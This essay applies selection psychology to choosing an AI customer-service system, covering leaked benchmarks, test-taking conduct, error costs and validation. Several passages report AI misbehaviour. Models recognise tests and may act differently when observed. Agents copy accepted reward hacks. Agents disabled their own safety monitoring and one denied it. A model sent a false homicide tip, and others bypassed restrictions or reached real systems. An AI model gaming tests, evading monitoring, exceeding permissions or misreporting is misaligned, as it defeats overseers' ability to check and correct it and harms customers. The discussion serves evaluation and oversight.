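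### Leaked and rehearsed tests

Test questions leak when test-takers remember them. In 1994 Kaplan, an exam-coaching company, sent staff to sit a new computerised version of the GRE, the American admissions test for graduate school. They memorised many of the questions, which showed how insecure the test was. Employers who let applicants take tests at home have even less protection, since anyone can photograph a screen.

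Practice and coaching also raise scores. *Retesting in Selection* (Hausknecht et al., 2007) combined 50 studies of people who retook ability tests and found an average gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The gain was larger when people had coaching or saw identical questions. Some of it may be real improvement. An applicant who practises for a spreadsheet test gets better at spreadsheets, but memorising the answers raises the score without improving the skill.

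Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the web, where many benchmark questions appear along with their answers. Suppose a system can answer 70% of a benchmark's questions without having seen them, but 30% of the questions were in its training data and it gets all of those right. It scores 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 70, or 79%, and beats a system that scores 75% without having seen any of the questions. Leaks mislead a buyer mainly because some systems gain more than others. If every system had gained 9 points, the ranking would have stayed the same.

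One way to measure how much a leaked test raises scores is to write new questions of the same kind and compare the results. Hugh Zhang and his colleagues did this for a well-known set of school arithmetic problems in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Several families of models did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about as well on both sets.

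Developers can also inflate a leaderboard score without seeing any answers, by privately testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers, before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each get a score with a standard error of 5 points, the best score will be about 10 points too high on average. Meta's highly ranked entry was also an experimental version tuned for conversation, which differed from the model that buyers could download. An employer would treat this like an applicant sending someone else to take the test.

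The retailer's own emails are a private test, which gives good protection against leaks through training data. But each email sent to a model also goes to the company that hosts the model, so the contract should forbid that company to train on it. The retailer's own staff could still fit their prompts to the test emails, so they should adjust prompts on a separate set.

Emails that arrived after the developer finished training the model cannot have been in its training data, but the next version may have been trained on them. The emails' difficulty also changes from month to month. If one finalist answers June's emails and another answers December's, the retailer can't tell whether a lower score is due to a weaker system or harder emails.

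Staff can check for memorised answers by taking an old email and changing a fact that decides the case, such as the number of days since delivery from 28 to 34, so that the right answer changes from a refund to a refusal. A configuration that passes 90% of the originals and 70% of the variants may have memorised the originals, or the variants may be harder. If the other finalists also drop by about 20 points, harder variants are the more likely explanation. Variants cannot detect whether a system has been trained on the whole type of case. Such a system might do well on every version of a late return and badly on a complaint the test doesn't cover.

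A private test also removes one clue that a model is being tested, though others remain. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) describes how models can recognise well-known benchmarks from their training data.

### Typical and maximum performance

Psychologists call it faking when applicants describe themselves as more careful or patient than they are, and applicants have good reason to do it. Scott Birkeland and his co-authors found in a 2006 meta-analysis that job applicants scored nearly half a standard deviation higher on conscientiousness than non-applicants.

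Applicants may also try harder in a test than they usually do at work. Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Lawrence Fogli studied this among supermarket cashiers in *Relations Between Measures of Typical and Maximum Job Performance* (1988). In a test, cashiers checked out a standard load of groceries as quickly and accurately as they could. Electronic tills recorded the same cashiers' speed and errors during ordinary work. The two speed measures correlated only weakly, so the fastest cashiers in the test were often not the fastest on a normal day.

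Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli said the test measured maximum performance, which is how people perform when they know someone is evaluating them, accept an instruction to do their best, and have to keep up the effort only briefly. Typical performance is how they perform the rest of the time. It depends more on motivation and is usually what an employer pays for.

A configuration's behaviour could change after a test if it can tell a test from real use, even though its effort doesn't fade. If every finalist behaved a little better under test, the retailer would overestimate them all but still choose the right one, whereas it might choose the wrong one if only some did.

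### Do models recognise tests, and does it change what they do?

Models can often tell when a conversation comes from a test. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. They scored each model on how often it rated a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. The models scored between 76% and 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of three commercial developers did better than its predecessors.

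A model can recognise a test even when the tasks are realistic. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the purpose of the professional tasks in GDPval, it nearly always chose practical work over measuring performance. But it identified the same tasks as tests about nine times in ten when asked where they came from.

However, these models were answering a direct question. A model handling a refund may not consider whether it is being tested, and if it does, it may not act differently. The evidence on whether models act differently is mixed. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) adjusted models' internal activity to strengthen or weaken their recognition of tests. Safety-related behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change differed between models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) contrasts this with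 a study by Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed models' written remarks about being in a test and found little or no effect on the models' answers.

Such remarks can be rare. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models showed signs of treating the exchange as a test less than 5% of the time in every condition. But a model may recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that internal activity differed between test prompts and real ones in all six models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found very few such remarks, but states that models are probably sometimes aware of a test without revealing it.

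*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. Such an assessment examines whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness of being tested the researchers measured.

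For the retailer, it matters more if a configuration recognises a test of conduct than a test of skill. Recognising a test won't enable a configuration to read a courier's photograph if it otherwise can't, but a configuration that can issue a refund without approval might hold back during a test and go ahead in real use.

Suppose a configuration in real use would break a rule in 5% of the cases where the rule gets in the way of finishing the task. A test of 100 such cases would have a 99.4% chance of catching at least one violation. If the configuration recognised 80% of the cases as tests and followed the rule in all of those, the chance would fall to 63%. If it recognised every case, its test results would be the same as those of a system that always follows the rule.

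The retailer can reduce this risk by making the test resemble the job, with real emails, full order histories, and the same prompt and tools. It can't eliminate the risk before deployment, so it should check afterwards whether the configuration follows the rules as often on live mail as it did in the test.

### Integrity tests and references

Psychologists use "counterproductive work behaviour" for acts that harm an employer or colleagues, such as theft, sabotage or falsifying records. *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance*, by Viswesvaran and Ones, discusses it alongside task performance and contextual performance, and reports that the different parts of job performance correlate positively. People who do their tasks well therefore tend to cause less harm, but some skilled employees do cause harm, and their skill can help them hide it, as when an accountant embezzles for ten years undetected.

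Employers use integrity tests to predict such behaviour. Some ask directly about past dishonesty and attitudes to theft, while others are personality questionnaires on traits such as reliability and thrill-seeking. Their estimated validity for overall job performance is 0.31 in the revised figures, but it is harder to establish how well they predict misconduct. Chad Van Iddekinge and his co-authors, in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (2012), found a corrected correlation of 0.42 with misconduct that workers admitted, but only 0.15 with misconduct that other people reported or employers recorded. The 0.42 may be too high because someone who is frank on one questionnaire is probably frank on another, and the 0.15 may be too low because employers miss much of the misconduct.

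A questionnaire is a poor way to check an AI system's conduct, because most models readily agreed with the statements in Fu and Shi's hiring test. The retailer can instead watch whether a configuration issues unauthorised refunds in a copy of the order system.

Employers also ask for references. A former manager may have watched the applicant work for years, much longer than any test lasts. But applicants choose their own referees, and many companies confirm only job titles and dates for fear of lawsuits.

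### System cards, incident reports and outside evaluators

The closest thing an AI model has to a job reference is its system card, in which the developer describes the model and the tests done before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers violations of the company's usage policy, the safety of agents that use computers, and reward hacking, which means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it. The developer has information that nobody else has, but it sells the model and hasn't tested the retailer's configuration.

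Developers have also begun to publish reports of misconduct by their AI systems. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In October, it disclosed that its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them then denied it (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*).

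Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), also from October, groups its cases into four categories, in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or access token, or used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact.

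Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes how Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police form on 18 July. The model was inventing and performing example tasks on random web pages when it came across the case. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Its instructions forbade it to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A list of forbidden actions will always have gaps. The retailer may forbid unauthorised refunds but not think to forbid inventing a statement from the courier.

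Incident reports are more useful for deciding what to test than for comparing developers. The catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. A buyer who only counted incidents would penalise the company that disclosed the most. The count also leaves out how many tasks the agents completed without incident.

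Misconduct results also depend on the circumstances of the test. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. The result is alarming for anyone running similar tests, but it doesn't show how often a model would misbehave at a complaints desk.

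Developers can miss incidents in their own records. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed another set. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found that set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and it contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

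If an outside evaluator such as METR can read a developer's own transcripts, it can check claims that a buyer would otherwise have to take on trust. But METR has no reason to examine how a model handles one retailer's refund limits.

### Testing whether a system stops

The retailer can test whether a configuration follows its rules by using cases that the configuration cannot finish without breaking one. Suppose refunds above $200 need a supervisor's approval. A customer is owed $260 and wants the money today, but no supervisor is available. The configuration should pass the case on and tell the customer when to expect a decision. If it issues the $260 or splits it into two refunds of $130, it has broken the rule, even if the customer is satisfied.

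As in the work sample, the grader should check the order system as well as the reply. Case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog include agents that altered records or hid a code change. Recording whether the configuration reported the obstacle also helps, because one that drops the case without saying so has kept to the limit but left the customer without an answer.

The test also needs similar cases in which the refund is allowed. Otherwise, a configuration that refers every email to staff would get a perfect score. Some cases should test conduct that no written rule mentions, such as whether the configuration makes up a missing courier record.

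### When agents see others cheat

A system that obeys a restriction in one setting may not do so in another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Vaid told them not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task, so an honest agent had to fail the faulty test or report it. The 17 experiments used about 20,000 agents, most running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

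When agents using that model worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those who saw a cheat that the record marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Agents may have cheated because they treated the acceptance as permission. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents who cheated fell from 96% to 68%. Even without a cheat to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated when their instructions said that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. But the cheat also showed agents a method that worked. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

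A warning from an honest teammate in the team chat helped much more before the system had accepted a cheat than afterwards. With the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the earlier cheat had passed, and 82% cheated when it showed that the system had accepted it.

Models differed greatly. When Claude Opus 5.5 could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so this result isn't a reason to trust every Claude model. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often such cheating would start or spread at a complaints desk.

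They do suggest that the retailer should control what a configuration sees during the test. An order's history might show that someone once issued a $260 refund without approval and the system accepted it. The retailer could run its restriction cases with and without such notes and compare the results. It could also start a new session for each email. In Vaid's experiments, agents that saw an accepted cheat on their first problem cheated on the second in 70% of conversations, compared with 32% when the first record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%.

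### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a configuration gets through every conduct test without a violation. If its true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on the rate, at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a violation | Upper limit on the true rate | Violations in 10,000 emails at that rate |
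|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 580 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

So the retailer could still have about 100 violations a month even if a test of 300 emails finds none. The true number may be much lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 5.5 could still cheat up to 3.5% of the time in the setting of Vaid's study, despite its 84 honest reports there.

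The retailer can learn more from the same number of trials by using only cases where a rule gets in the way. If such cases make up 2% of its mail, it receives 200 a month. If the system breaks no rules in 300 of these trials, it would probably break them in no more than about 1% of such cases, or 2 a month. This estimate covers only the kinds of violation the retailer thought to test. As in the work sample, the trials also have to differ from one another.

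Violations can be rare enough for a small test to miss. Tarre (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* that 6 of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search involved access to real systems. That is about one run in 23,500, and a sample of 300 runs would have had only a 1.3% chance of including one. In the UK institute's test of Mythos 5, the rate was 21%, and a few dozen runs were enough to reveal the problem. Many of the 141,006 runs may never have had a working internet connection, so the lower rate doesn't show how often the models would break in when they could.

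*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs. To confirm a rate that low for its own configuration, the retailer would need about 30,000 trials with no circumvention. It cannot run that many, and even if it could, the result would still describe behaviour under test.

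The retailer can get more protection against violations of its rules about money from the order system than from further testing. If the order system requires a supervisor's code to pay out more than $200 on an order, the configuration cannot exceed that limit without one, whatever its tendencies. But no setting in the order system can stop the configuration from telling a customer something false, so the retailer has to rely on a minimum standard in its conduct tests and on checking replies after deployment to guard against that.

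## Combining results, setting cut-offs and weighing costs

By now the retailer has several results for each finalist: a benchmark score, pass rates on four kinds of email, grades for tone, the outcome of the conduct tests, and a price. One system will rarely be best on all of them, so the retailer has to decide how much each one counts.

### Formula or overall impression

The retailer could show the results to a few managers and let them agree on a favourite. Psychologists call this holistic combination. Mechanical combination applies the same formula, such as a simple average, to every candidate. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) compared the two methods across 25 samples of workers and students. The experts who made the holistic judgments generally had all the information used in the formula, and often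 more.

In the nine samples on job performance, formulas had an average validity of 0.44, compared with 0.28 for experts. Some of the formulas had weights fitted to the people they were tested on, which inflates the average. The estimate for a new group of applicants is 0.40. Formulas also predicted promotion better than experts did, at 0.42 against 0.36, but that advantage disappears when validity is estimated for a new group.

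The likely cause is inconsistency. A manager may weigh tone heavily for one finalist and hardly notice it for the next. Earlier research found that a formula built from an expert's own past judgements usually predicts better than the expert does. People are still good at collecting the information, so the retailer's employees should keep grading replies and use the formula only to combine the grades.

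Kuncel and colleagues say that experts, preferably several together, can set the weights when a small organisation has too little data to work them out, and that predictions change little when the weights are somewhat off. The retailer would need to do this, because it can't estimate weights from four finalists. It should fix them before anyone sees the results. Managers who dislike the winner could still overrule the formula, as long as they write down why, so that someone can later check whether their exceptions were wise. There seems to be no similar study of people choosing AI systems, but the people judging them would be just as inconsistent.

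### Which weaknesses can be offset

The retailer needs both an average and hurdles. An average is compensatory, so a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. A hurdle is a minimum that a candidate must meet whatever its other scores. The textbook chapter *Selection Decisions* calls a set of such minimums the "no excuses" method.

| Requirement | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
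| Customer data stays in permitted countries | Hurdle, checked first | It is a legal duty, and checking costs almost nothing |
| Safety and legal complaints | Hurdle | Friendly replies to other customers do not make up for an injury |
| No unauthorised refunds | Hurdle | A system that ignores its limits may ignore others |
| Tone and speed | Compensatory | A slightly stiff reply within a minute may please a customer as much as a warm one an hour later |
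| Price | Compensatory | The retailer can weigh it directly against the cost of errors |

Each hurdle relies on a single imperfect score, so it can reject a good system or pass a weak one. Suppose the retailer requires at least 38 correct replies to 40 safety complaints. A system whose true accuracy is 95% would fail about a third of the time, while one whose true accuracy is 85% would pass about 5% of the time. Adding hurdles makes it more likely that a good system will be rejected. If it has a 10% chance of wrongly failing each of four independent hurdles, it has a 34% chance of failing at least one. The retailer should therefore use hurdles only for the few requirements that strengths elsewhere can't offset, and give those requirements the most test cases.

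Hurdles can also save money if an employer gives the cheap tests to everyone and the expensive ones only to those who remain. At three minutes a reply, grading 200 emails from each of forty models would cost $12,000, compared with $1,200 for four finalists. However, *The Utility of Personnel Selection Decisions* (Ock and Oswald, 2018) found in simulations that giving every applicant every test and combining the scores led to better hires than staged hurdles, and was usually worth the extra cost. The result depends on what the tests cost and how much candidates differ, so the tutorial *Compensatory versus multiple-hurdle selection simulation* recommends varying both instead of relying on one estimate. For the retailer, a lenient first cut by benchmark score is a reasonable compromise.

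### Setting a cut-off from the cost of errors

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) argue in *Smart Alone, Blind Together* that the accuracy a system needs depends on how much harm its mistakes do. They studied AI systems that act on guesses about their teammates. If, compared with doing nothing, a wrong guess loses ℓ times as much as a right one gains, the system should act only when its accuracy exceeds ℓ/(1 + ℓ). Employers often pick a round minimum such as 90%, but that threshold fits only a system whose mistakes lose nine times as much as its successes gain.

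The retailer's alternative to an AI system is its own staff. Suppose an employee takes six minutes per email, which costs $3, and gets 4% of each kind of email wrong, while an AI reply costs 10 cents. The system saves $2.90 per email, so the retailer can accept more errors from it than from staff, as long as the extra errors cost no more than that saving. The highest error rate worth accepting is 4% plus $2.90 divided by the cost of an error.

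| Kind of email | Average cost of an error | Highest acceptable error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Routine refund | $15 | 23.3% |
| Disputed delivery | $60 | 8.8% |
| Safety or legal complaint | $2,000 | 4.1% |
| Attempted fraud | $150 | 5.9% |

A 23% error rate on refunds would save money at these prices, but few retailers would accept it. The $15 figure probably leaves out the cost of losing customers who stop buying without complaining. This is a reason to check the prices before trusting the cut-offs.

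The retailer still needs a hurdle for safety errors, even though the table includes their cost in dollars. The $2,000 figure is an average of many harmless cases and a few terrible ones, and nobody knows it precisely. A hurdle protects the retailer if the estimate is much too low.

Dollars are a convenient common scale for requirements that can offset one another. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) add up the costs of running the model, delays, errors, and cases the model declines to answer. Suppose one finalist costs 2 cents per email and gets 5% of routine refunds wrong, while another costs 12 cents and gets 2.5% wrong. If each error costs $15, the first costs $0.02 + $0.75, or 77 cents per email, and the second costs $0.12 + $0.375, or about 50 cents. The second model costs less overall whenever an error costs more than $4. A thirty-second delay hardly matters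 for email, though it would in a live chat. Each email that a system hands over to staff costs another $3.

Zellinger and Thomson conclude that organisations automating meaningful work should typically use the most powerful model available, because errors usually cost far more than computing. On difficult mathematics questions, models that reason at length were worth their higher price once an error cost more than a cent, if delay cost nothing. If delay cost $10 a minute, an error had to cost more than $10. The advice is sound if the more powerful model makes fewer errors in the role, but a benchmark may not show whether it does when the finalists are close. The cost of an error is also hard to estimate. In their example, Zellinger and Thomson put a wrong medical diagnosis at $333, based on malpractice payouts, which leaves out the harm to patients who never sue.

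### The size and spread of errors

All these calculations use an average cost per error, but two systems with the same error rate may make errors of very different sizes. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) gave the same task 20 times to OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2, which newer models have since overtaken. The task came from a 2016 competition in which teams of statisticians each wrote a single program to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 simulated datasets that they could not see.

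Three of the 20 programs did not run. Eight did about as well as the middling human teams. Five were catastrophically wrong, with typical errors ranging from about 3 to more than 200 billion standard deviations. For comparison, statisticians usually call an effect of 0.8 standard deviations large. The human entries differed very little from one another.

A pass rate would hide most of this. The model would score 85% if a pass meant running without a crash, and 40% if it meant matching the middling teams. Under the second standard, a program slightly worse than those teams would count the same as one that was wrong by billions. Perrett and colleagues therefore want evaluators to repeat the same task and report how large the errors are and how much they vary.

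The study covers one model and one task, so it can't show how common such failures are. The failures did follow a pattern that a buyer could use. All eight of the better programs relied on a ready-made statistical package, while the five worst tried to build a method from scratch. Perrett and colleagues object that better instructions would reflect the skill of the person who wrote them. That matters when testing whether the model equals an expert, but a buyer is choosing a configuration, which can include an instruction to use the package.

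The retailer can record the size of each refund error in dollars. Suppose one configuration makes 20 errors in 1,000 refunds, each $10 too much, or $200 in total. Another makes only five errors, so its pass rate is better (99.5% against 98%), but one of them is a refund of $4,000 instead of $40, which brings its total to about $4,000. A $200 refund limit in the order system would have reduced that error to $160, so the retailer should set such limits before it compares the systems.

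### What another test adds

Each further test costs money, so its incremental validity, or what it adds to the tests already in use, matters more than its validity alone. For two tests with validities r₁ and r₂ and a correlation of r₁₂ with each other, the best weighted combination has a validity of

R = √[(r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)]

Suppose that among the four finalists the benchmark has a validity of 0.37, as in the earlier example of range restriction, and the email test has a validity of 0.60. The two scores correlate at 0.22 among the finalists, compared with 0.50 across all forty models. The combined validity is then √[(0.137 + 0.36 − 0.098) / 0.952], or about 0.65. Adding the benchmark raises validity by 0.05 over the email test alone. The retailer already has the benchmark scores, so it may as well use them.

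Suppose the retailer replaced the benchmark with a second email test that has a validity of 0.40 but correlates at 0.70 with the first. The second test is a better predictor than the benchmark, but the combined validity would stay at 0.60 because the first test already provides nearly all the same useful information.

The best weights here would give the email test about twice as much influence as the benchmark. Equal weights would still give a validity of 0.62, so the retailer loses little if its experts guess the weights badly.

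### What better selection is worth

To decide whether a test is worth its cost, the retailer needs to turn validity into money. Hubert Brogden proposed a way to do this in 1949, and Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser later added the cost of testing. It works like the earlier calculation of extra acceptable replies, but with performance in dollars. For one choice among n finalists, the version that Cabrera and Raju (2001) give in *Utility Analysis* becomes

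expected gain = validity × expected highest standard score × value of one standard deviation − cost of testing

The gain from selection is relative to choosing at random. With four finalists, the highest score will be about 1.03 standard deviations above average. Suppose one standard deviation of performance is worth $50,000 a year.

| Predictor | Validity | Expected gain per year before testing costs |
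|---|---|---|
| General benchmark | 0.37 | $19,100 |
| Work sample | 0.60 (assumed) | $30,900 |

The work sample is worth about $11,800 a year more. If grading costs $1,200 and a safe copy of the order system costs $8,000, the retailer gains a net $2,600 in the first year. If it replaces the AI system after six months, it loses $3,300 on this round, though it can use the copy again.

The $50,000 is the hardest number to estimate. For human jobs, researchers ask supervisors what an average worker and a very good one are worth, or use 40% to 70% of salary. An AI system has no salary, but the retailer can estimate the figure from what errors cost it. If staff still handle safety and legal complaints, each percentage point of errors on the other emails costs about $30,600 a year. A standard deviation of $50,000 then means systems typically differ by less than two points. If they typically differed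 by five, the work sample's advantage would be about $36,000.

### How far to trust the estimate

The model assumes that performance rises in a straight line with test scores, that scores follow a bell curve, that the employer picks the top scorer, and that better-rated performance is worth proportionally more money. Using it also requires knowing the test's validity, which nobody has measured for an AI system answering complaints.

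Critics have long argued that such estimates are too high. John Boudreau, a scholar of human resource management, pointed out that they ignored taxes, the extra costs that come with higher output, and the lower value of money that arrives later, and he extended the formula to include them. If testing costs are deductible, taxes alone can't make a worthwhile test a bad one, because they reduce the gain and the cost by the same proportion. Boudreau also showed that the old estimates could be too low, because they left out the gains from using the same test on later groups of applicants.

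The comparison with random choice is a more serious problem, because hardly any employer chooses at random. In *Utility Analysis for Multiple Selection Devices and Multiple Outcomes*, Sturman and Judge (1995) recalculated earlier studies on the assumption that the employer already used an interview. They found that the usual method overstated the value of adding a new test by an average of 84%, but they had to assume how strongly each test correlated with the interview. They recommend using incremental validity instead. For the retailer, adding the email test to the benchmark raises the validity from 0.37 to 0.65. That increase is worth about $14,000 a year, less than half of the $30,900 in the table.

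These estimates have not always persuaded managers. Cabrera and Raju describe an experiment in which managers were less likely to support a new selection procedure after seeing its estimated dollar value. Other researchers did not reproduce this result, especially when the explanations were clearer, but none found managers strongly enthusiastic.

I think the model is most useful for finding a test's break-even point. If the email test costs $9,200, the retailer doesn't need to know whether it is worth $14,000 or $30,000, but the retailer should hesitate if the test costs $25,000.

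An expected gain is also an average over many choices. An employer who hires 200 clerks will probably get close to that average, but the retailer makes only one choice. Even with a validity of 0.60, the top scorer of four systems has about a 25% chance of being worse than the average system of its kind. With the benchmark alone, the chance is about 35%.

### One system's errors in every copy

The utility model also uses only the average number of errors, so it doesn't account for whether they happen together. Suppose twenty employees share the retailer's email, and each has a 5% chance of misunderstanding a clause in the returns policy that matters in 200 emails a month. On average, they get 10 of those emails wrong. If one configuration with the same 5% chance answers all the email, the average is still 10, but there is a 95% chance that it gets none wrong and a 5% chance that it gets all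 200 wrong. When the retailer notices the mistake, though, it can correct every copy at once.

One way to try to catch such errors is to have several copies of a model answer each email and compare the results. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested this approach on 15 models that anyone can download, using 529 questions that call for rough numerical estimates. Across the questions, the errors of two copies of one model correlated at 0.91, and those of two different models at 0.59. Averaging the answers of thirty copies reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. If the copies' errors had been independent and unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been at least 74%.

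Better models make fewer errors, but copies of the same model still tend to make the same ones. Beaumaster and Schrater found that the rate of individual errors about teammates fell from 32% with GPT-5.4-mini to 11% with Claude Opus 5.5. The chance that three copies were all wrong fell only from 16% to 9%. If the errors had been independent, that chance would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.15%.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more errors in common. A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models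 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best one. For safety complaints, an employee or a simple program would give the retailer a better check than a second language model.

### Several systems, or none

A retailer can easily send different emails to different AI systems, whereas an employer can rarely hire different people for different letters. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) estimates that sending every question to the model best suited to it would cut errors by an average of 54% compared with the best single model, assuming perfect knowledge of which model to choose. In *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) tested real methods of choosing among eight small models, and the best recovered only 7.5% to 14.4% of the possible gain.

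*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten such methods on 21 sets of questions. No model was best at everything, but several of the methods, including a commercial one, did no better than always using the best single model. The leading methods did about as well as choosing one model for each set of questions, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from matching models to broad categories such as mathematics or programming. The retailer's four kinds of email are also broad categories.

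In the earlier work sample, finalist 2 did better on routine refunds and disputed deliveries, finalist 1 did better on safety and legal complaints, and they tied on fraud. If finalist 1 answered only the safety complaints and finalist 2 answered everything else, errors would cost about $100,600 per 10,000 emails, compared with $115,000 for finalist 1 alone. But something has to sort the emails first, and if it missed one safety complaint in twenty, finalist 2 would receive 40 of them. Its higher failure rate on those would add about $12,000, which is most of the saving. The retailer also chose the winner in each category from a few dozen emails, so some of the apparent advantage is probably luck.

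The retailer can also leave some of the work to staff, an option the utility model leaves out because it only compares the finalists with one another. Under the cut-offs calculated from the cost of errors, both finalists qualify for routine refunds. Neither qualifies for disputed deliveries, where they failed 20% and 10% of the emails against a limit of 8.8%, or for fraud, where both failed 20%. On safety complaints, finalist 1 failed two emails out of 40, or 5%, against a limit of 4.1%. With one fewer failure it would have met the limit, so the retailer should have staff answer these complaints until it has tested many more of them.

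## Trial deployment, local validation and retesting after changes

The retailer now has two finalists that look good enough for routine refunds, but all of its evidence comes from old emails. An employer choosing between two people would have to hire one and find out later whether the tests were right, but the retailer can try both finalists on live mail before it commits. It will have to keep testing afterwards, because the configuration and the mail will change.

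### Checking a procedure on your own hires

A local validation study checks whether a selection procedure works for one employer. The employer tests every applicant, hires without looking at the new test's scores if it can, measures performance six or twelve months later, and correlates the scores with performance. Hiring on the scores would narrow their range among the people hired, a problem called range restriction.

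Few employers hire enough people to validate a test locally. If test scores and performance ratings correlate at 0.3, an employer needs about 85 hires to have an 80% chance of detecting the relationship at the 5% significance level. Unreliable ratings and range restriction can easily lower the correlation to 0.2, which raises the number needed to about 190. A firm that hires ten clerks a year would take 19 years to reach that number, and the job would have changed long before then.

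The retailer's first trial provided even weaker evidence. Its email test correlated at 0.77 with live replies across five configurations, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.35 to 0.98. Because that range includes zero, the trial didn't establish that the test had any predictive value.

### Borrowing evidence from other workplaces

Psychologists have developed ways for a small employer to use evidence from other workplaces. The most common is validity generalisation, which combines many studies of one kind of test in similar jobs to estimate how much their results differ beyond what chance would produce. Suppose the correlations in 30 studies of about 60 clerks each average 0.22, with a standard deviation of 0.14. Chance alone would produce a variance of (1 − 0.22²)²/59, or 0.0153, which is 78% of the observed 0.0196. The true correlations would then have a standard deviation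 of about 0.07, and would be above 0.14 in roughly nine workplaces out of ten. A new employer can reasonably expect the test to work if the job resembles those in the studies and researchers didn't leave disappointing results unpublished.

Transportability means relying on a single good study from another employer. The US government's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) allow this if, among other conditions, job analyses show that people in both jobs perform substantially the same major work behaviours.

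Synthetic validity is for jobs that nobody has studied as a whole. The analyst splits the job into components, finds out from other jobs how well the test predicts each component, and puts the results together. Suppose complaints work consists of applying a policy (weight 0.5), weighing evidence (0.3) and calming customers (0.2), and a test correlates with these at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. If performance on any two components correlates at 0.5, the test's estimated validity for the whole job is

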